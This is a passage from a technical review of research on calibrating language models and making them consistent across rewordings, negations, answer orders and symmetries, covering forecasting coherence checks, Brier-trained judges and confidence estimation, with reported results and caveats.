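Two of the four penalized runs in the first experiment collapsed. Some answers settled at 0.5, and others became extreme and consistent with each other but unrelated to the truth. A model trained only to agree across rewordings fails in the same way when it answers "yes" to everything. With the Brier term, most runs stayed accurate, and the remaining differences in accuracy were no larger than the variation between runs.

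In an ablation, the Brier term alone cut the negation penalty to 0.118, because it teaches the model the right probability for both a claim and its negation. But disagreement between the Russian and English questions fell only when the arbitrage penalty was included.

The results were similar for Phi-3.5, which has 3.8 billion parameters. Its accuracy on facts rose from 77.6 to 82.2 per cent. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on facts collapsed to 51.3 per cent in one of four runs. Four further runs with a smaller penalty or a larger Brier term did not collapse. The study has a single author and has not been peer-reviewed. Its test questions use the same templates as its training questions, so it is better evidence that the method can work than that it works on ordinary text.

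Less is known about more complex rules. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* says researchers have not explored fine-tuning models directly against violations of implication or conjunction (the rule that "A and B" can't be more probable than A). Richardson and colleagues doubt that such rules could replace next-token prediction. An observed text specifies every token, while a rule such as "exactly one of these is true" leaves several possibilities open and so teaches the model less.

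Some rules can hold by construction. If a preference model gives each response a single score s and computes

P(a is better than b) = σ(s(a) − s(b))

then its probabilities for the two orders of a pair always add up to 1. Its preferences are also transitive, because scores can't go round in a circle. This fits the separate scoring of options that removes position bias, and it has a similar limitation: a response can't gain or lose value depending on what it is compared with.

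### Does coherence improve forecasts?

Forecasting is a natural use for these checks because a contradiction is visible before anyone knows the outcome. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, wrote ten rules for related questions. One says that the probability of P times the probability of Q given P must equal the probability of "P and Q". They score each violation by the sure profit it would allow against a market maker whose prices follow a logarithmic rule. For a question and its negation, with probabilities p and q, the profit is

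−2 ln [√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for a question and its negation give a profit of about 0.01, the threshold for a violation. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, exceeded that threshold on 58 per cent of the negation pairs built from prediction-market questions.

Forecasters with fewer violations tended to have better Brier scores, but the link depended on the rule. For the conditional-probability rule, the correlation was 0.92 on prediction-market questions and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For negation, it was 0.60 on the prediction-market questions and −0.36 on the news questions. Better models may be both more coherent and more accurate, so Paleka and colleagues tested whether making forecasts more coherent also makes them more accurate. Their program took a question, generated related ones, asked GPT-4o-mini about each and adjusted the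 answers so that a bettor could no longer make a sure profit from them. The forecasts became more consistent on the rule used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

The repair example suggests why. The mathematical guarantee covers the whole group of answers, but the program returns only the repaired answer to the original question. Repairing 0.8 and 0.4 gives A a probability of 0.71, which is a worse forecast than the original 0.8 if A is true.

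Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 newer models on a stock's next-day return. They asked 14 related questions in separate sessions, then calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of returns but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. Buying a third of a unit of each range and selling a third of a unit of the combination guarantees a profit of 0.011.

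Average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Models ranked similarly on the two measures, with a correlation of 0.91. But a hundredfold difference in coherence can come with little difference in accuracy, so even large gains in coherence may improve forecasting only slightly.

When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions in one response, the contradictions almost disappeared. Adding irrelevant remarks, such as one about the charge level of the user's phone, often made the contradictions worse. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the guaranteed profit as a training reward, since it can be calculated without knowing the outcomes. But they point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent is perfectly coherent, so the reward would have to be combined with a score for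 accuracy.

Coherence also applies to how beliefs change over time. Today's forecast should equal the average forecast expected after new evidence, which is called the martingale property. For example, a forecaster who says 0.7 can expect new evidence to move the forecast to 0.9 or 0.5 with equal probability, because the average is still 0.7. If the forecaster expected an average of 0.8, the right forecast today would already be 0.8. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this property to detect entrenchment, in which a model's starting belief predicts the direction of its later changes.

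In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) turned the property into a training loss, though for multiple-choice questions instead of forecasts. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question many times in one sequence, with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled, although the model got no new evidence. Fine-tuning with a penalty on this drift made the beliefs more stable, and Kim and colleagues report no loss of accuracy. A stable belief can still be wrong, since a model that gives a false answer a probability of 0.9 every time also satisfies the property.

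## Do the three objectives help or hinder one another?

A model that always gave the true probability of each answer would be calibrated, treat equivalent wordings alike and ignore the order of options. The three properties therefore don't conflict in principle, but none of them guarantees another. For example, a model judging which of two responses is better might state 0.9 in one order and be right 90 per cent of the time, but always state 0.5 when the responses are swapped. It is calibrated in both orders, but the probability it states depends on the order.

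In experiments, models trained for calibration have also shown less position bias. Training for agreement is riskier, because a model that always gives the same answer looks certain whether or not it is right.

### Why the Brier score penalizes inconsistency

Averaging a model's probabilities over different option orders or wordings of a question lowers its Brier score by exactly the variance of those probabilities. Training with the Brier score on several versions of each question therefore penalizes inconsistency without a separate term. If a model gives a true claim 0.9 in one wording and 0.3 in another, its average score is 0.25. Giving 0.6 both times would lower the score to 0.16. A model that gives every question the same answer also removes the variance, but the rest of its score still depends on the truth, so this loss doesn't reward the collapse that a pure agreement penalty allows.

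### Judges that predict a distribution of preferences

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judge models in nearly this way. People often disagree about which of two responses is better, so the researchers, most of them at Google, taught the judge to state the share of people who would prefer response B. The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they told to answer as various randomly chosen personas. They compared two training methods with the same number of labels:

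- Supervised fine-tuning used 5,000 pairs of responses with ten labels each. If seven of the ten labels favoured B, the judge learned to write 0.7.
- Reinforcement learning used 50,000 pairs with one label each. The judge stated a probability p and earned 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the label favoured B and 0 otherwise. Another version used the log score, with p limited to between 0.001 and 0.999.

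Both rewards are based on proper scoring rules, so the judge can learn the distribution from single votes. Neither reward needs a separate term for correctness, because the judge can't affect the label and so can't raise its reward by failing on purpose.

The last two columns of the table measure position bias. The judge sees each response pair in both orders and gives a probability for each order. The final column shows the average distance between the sum of these two probabilities and 1.

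| Judge | Agreement with majority label | ECE | Same verdict in both orders | Distance of sum from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, untrained, with reasoning | 78.9% | 0.087 | 80.9% | 0.171 |
| Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned | 83.1% | 0.097 | 83.8% | 0.188 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Brier reward | 87.1% | 0.088 | 89.3% | 0.103 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, untrained, with reasoning | 72.4% | 0.169 | 64.0% | 0.312 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 82.6% | 0.134 | 82.8% | 0.183 |
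| Qwen-2.5-7B, Brier reward | 85.8% | 0.102 | 90.1% | 0.096 |

With the Brier reward, Qwen improved on every measure. Gemma became more accurate and less biased, but its ECE was no better than before training, and temperature scaling alone achieved an ECE of 0.083. Li and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's advantage over fine-tuning to its use of ten times as many pairs.

It is unclear how much of the fall in position bias came from training for calibration, because both methods also showed the judge every pair in both orders, with the label reversed, which is a standard way to reduce position bias. A control trained on the same doubled data with plain A-or-B labels would separate the two effects. Doubling the data didn't always reduce the bias. After Gemma was fine-tuned to reason before giving its probability, it gave the same verdict in both orders 78.0 per cent of the time,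 less often than before training.

Lower confidence can also make a judge look more symmetric than it is. Suppose a judge gives the second response a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.7 in the other, which sum to 1.6. Temperature scaling with T = 2 changes these to 0.75 and 0.60, which sum to 1.35, but the judge still prefers whichever response comes second. On Qwen, temperature scaling cut the average distance from 0.339 to 0.195, while the share of matching verdicts stayed at about 65 per cent.

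On JudgeBench, which has objectively right answers, the judges trained with the Brier reward scored 46.6 per cent (Gemma) and 44.9 per cent (Qwen), close to the 44.6 per cent scored by Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older commercial model. Li and colleagues conclude that the training didn't harm performance on objective tasks, but they don't report the two models' scores before training.

### Sampling answers across wordings

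A developer can also use inconsistency between wordings to estimate confidence, without training anything. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, start from the rule that

total variance = average variance within a wording + variance between wordings

For the model that says "yes" with probability 0.9 in one wording and 0.3 in another, the average variance within a wording is 0.15 and the variance between the wordings' means is 0.09, for a total of 0.24. Someone who samples only the first wording sees a variance of 0.09 and concludes that the model is nearly certain. Cox and colleagues handle free-text answers by turning each one into a vector and adding up the variances of the components.

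One study compared 12 answers sampled from a single wording with 12 sampled from six wordings, two from each. It describes the outcome as calibration, but the figures are AUROC, which measures how well the variance separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | TriviaQA, 1 and 6 wordings | Natural Questions, 1 and 6 wordings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.835, 0.864 | 0.692, 0.720 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.792, 0.836 | 0.681, 0.731 |
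| Llama 2 Base 7B | 0.875, 0.881 | 0.778, 0.779 |

Rewording didn't lower GPT-3.5's accuracy, since each answer still came from a normal question at the usual temperature. Raising the temperature also improved AUROC, but it made the answers more random and less accurate. The base model gained almost nothing from rewording because its answers depended less on the wording. All three models are old, so the size of the gains may not carry over to current ones.

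Comparing a model's answers to different wordings of a question helps measure its uncertainty only while those answers differ. If training removes the differences, extra wordings add no information. That does no harm if the model now answers "yes" with probability 0.6 to each wording, because a single wording then shows the right uncertainty. But if the model answers "yes" every time, its answers no longer show any uncertainty.

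### Does training for agreement inflate confidence?

The effect on confidence depends on how the training objective measures agreement. Take a yes-or-no question in two wordings, and suppose the model says "yes" with probability π in both. A KL penalty between the two distributions is zero whatever π is, so it doesn't favour certainty. A reward for sampled answers that match, like the one in Con-RAG, pays on average

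π² + (1 − π)²

which is 0.52 at π = 0.6 and 1 at π = 1. Suppose the more common answer to such questions is right 60 per cent of the time. Training for matching answers then raises the model's confidence from 0.6 to 1, just as a 0-or-1 reward for correctness does, but without using any right answers.

Fine-tuning on saved responses, as in BCT, can preserve or harm calibration. If the developer samples the responses at a temperature of 1, the model learns to reproduce its original probabilities. But if the developer saves only the most probable response to each question, the model learns to assign that response a probability near 1.

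The evidence that repetition can hide errors comes from models that were not trained for agreement. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models using semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for instruction-tuned ones. The researchers also resampled each confident error from post-trained models ten times, and in 68.4 per cent of cases the model gave the same invented name every time.

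GPT-4.1 shows the same weakness on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. When at least 80 per cent of its samples agreed on an answer, that answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time, according to *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026). *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) argues that wrong answers coincide more often in reasoning models, but its test of whether this weakens majority voting was inconclusive (p = 0.10).

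A model used to judge responses can give the same verdict on repeated runs and still favour one position. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 16 judges for repeatability and position bias. Qwen3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeatability, yet one position won about 69 per cent of its comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988, and one position won about 62 per cent. Such high scores are unsurprising because the temperature was set to 0. High repeatability doesn't cause position bias, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.977 with a split of about 54 to 46. But repeating a test can't detect the bias, because a judge that always chose the first response would be perfectly repeatable.

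A model can still report its uncertainty in words when its samples all agree. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested two model families on 100 trivia questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. All three further samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

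However, stated confidence is sensitive to wording. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent prompts to ask for confidence in the same answers, the stated confidence changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. Training for calibration doesn't remove this problem. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, a Llama model trained with RLCR gave widely varying confidences to responses that expressed the same answer.

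### Making agreement a sign of being right

A developer can train a model's stated confidence to correct for misleading agreement. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes training targets based on the accuracy observed at each level of agreement, with a little noise added. If answers with full agreement are right 70 per cent of the time, the model learns to state a confidence of about 0.7 for them. Full agreement was so common that the researchers had to remove many of the questions that produced it to balance the training data.

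CSR, the method in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, changes the agreement itself. With Q equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s for the share of the other sampled answers that mean the same, the reward is

Q + λ · [Q · s + (1 − Q)(1 − s)]

The reward is higher when right answers agree with one another and when wrong answers differ. Suppose three of eight answers are right. Each of the five wrong answers then gets a reward of 0.43λ if they are identical, or λ if they are all different.

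Compared with ordinary RLVR on four sets of factual questions, CSR cut average ECE from 0.19 to 0.11 for Llama, from 0.26 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.21 to 0.13 for Mistral. Average accuracy changed by −1.8, −1.0 and +0.1 points, respectively. The largest drop in accuracy was 3.8 points, for Llama on HotpotQA, the dataset used in training.

The reward may explain some of that loss. CSR raises λ during training until it exceeds the weight on correctness. At λ = 1.5, if only two of eight answers are right, each right answer earns 1.21, while a wrong answer that appears only once earns 1.5. On hard questions, training can therefore favour unrepeated wrong answers over right ones.

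### When a built-in symmetry is wrong

A network with a built-in symmetry applies that symmetry even to data that lack it. In *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions*, Berman, Ginesin and colleagues (2025) study how this affects calibration. In one example, 20 points lie on a circle, 14 of one colour and six of the other, and the network's output can't change when the circle rotates. The network has to give all 20 points the same colour and confidence, so its accuracy is at most 70 per cent. If it predicts the more common colour, its ECE is 0 with a confidence of 0.7, but 0.2 with a confidence of 0.9.

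Berman and colleagues prove upper and lower limits on the ECE of such networks. With two classes, the upper limit is 1 minus the smallest error rate that the symmetry forces on the network, so here it is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A worse mismatch lowers this limit only because a network that must make mistakes can't be right every time with zero confidence, not because its calibration is better. The lower limit comes from the network's guaranteed accuracy. Even the rarer colour is correct for 30 per cent of the points, so a network with a confidence of 0.1 has an ECE of at least 0.2.

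A wrong symmetry therefore doesn't force miscalibration, since the network can output 0.7 everywhere. The evidence that mismatch worsens calibration comes from an experiment on artificial data that Berman and colleagues designed to produce this effect. A network that ignored the height of each point had to classify points arranged in spirals. Its ECE reached about 0.25 when height mattered for most of the labels, and fell as the share of data with the right symmetry rose.

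Building more rotations into the model raised accuracy on photographs of galaxies, which look equally valid at any angle, but had no consistent effect on ECE. None of these experiments used language models. In Khan and colleagues' tests of small Qwen3 models, averaging predictions over different orders of the answer options raised accuracy and lowered ECE, so a correct symmetry can improve both.

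### Has anyone trained for all three?

A brief search of preprints in October 2026 found no study that set out to train one language model for calibration, continuity and symmetry together and measured all three. Dragonevskiy's training comes closest. It combines a Brier term with penalties on contradictions under negation and between languages, but translation is only one of many ways to reword a question.

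CalMO combines calibration with continuity, but only in an image classifier. Berman and colleagues connect all three properties in one theorem, which gives a lower bound on ECE for an invariant network whose confidence has a known Lipschitz constant. In their worked example, the bound is about 0.001, which is too small to be useful in practice.

*Position* proposes a broader programme in which calibration is one of several forms of self-consistency. Before answering, the model outputs a probability that its answer will be correct, and a proper scoring rule compares this probability with its accuracy over repeated attempts. This comparison requires known answers, while checking whether two wordings of a question get the same answer does not, so a joint method could use unlabelled questions for only part of its training. The objectives may also interfere with one another, because *Confident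 in a Confidence Score* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning can significantly change how well existing confidence measures are calibrated. A developer who adds consistency training to a calibrated model would therefore need to measure its calibration again.
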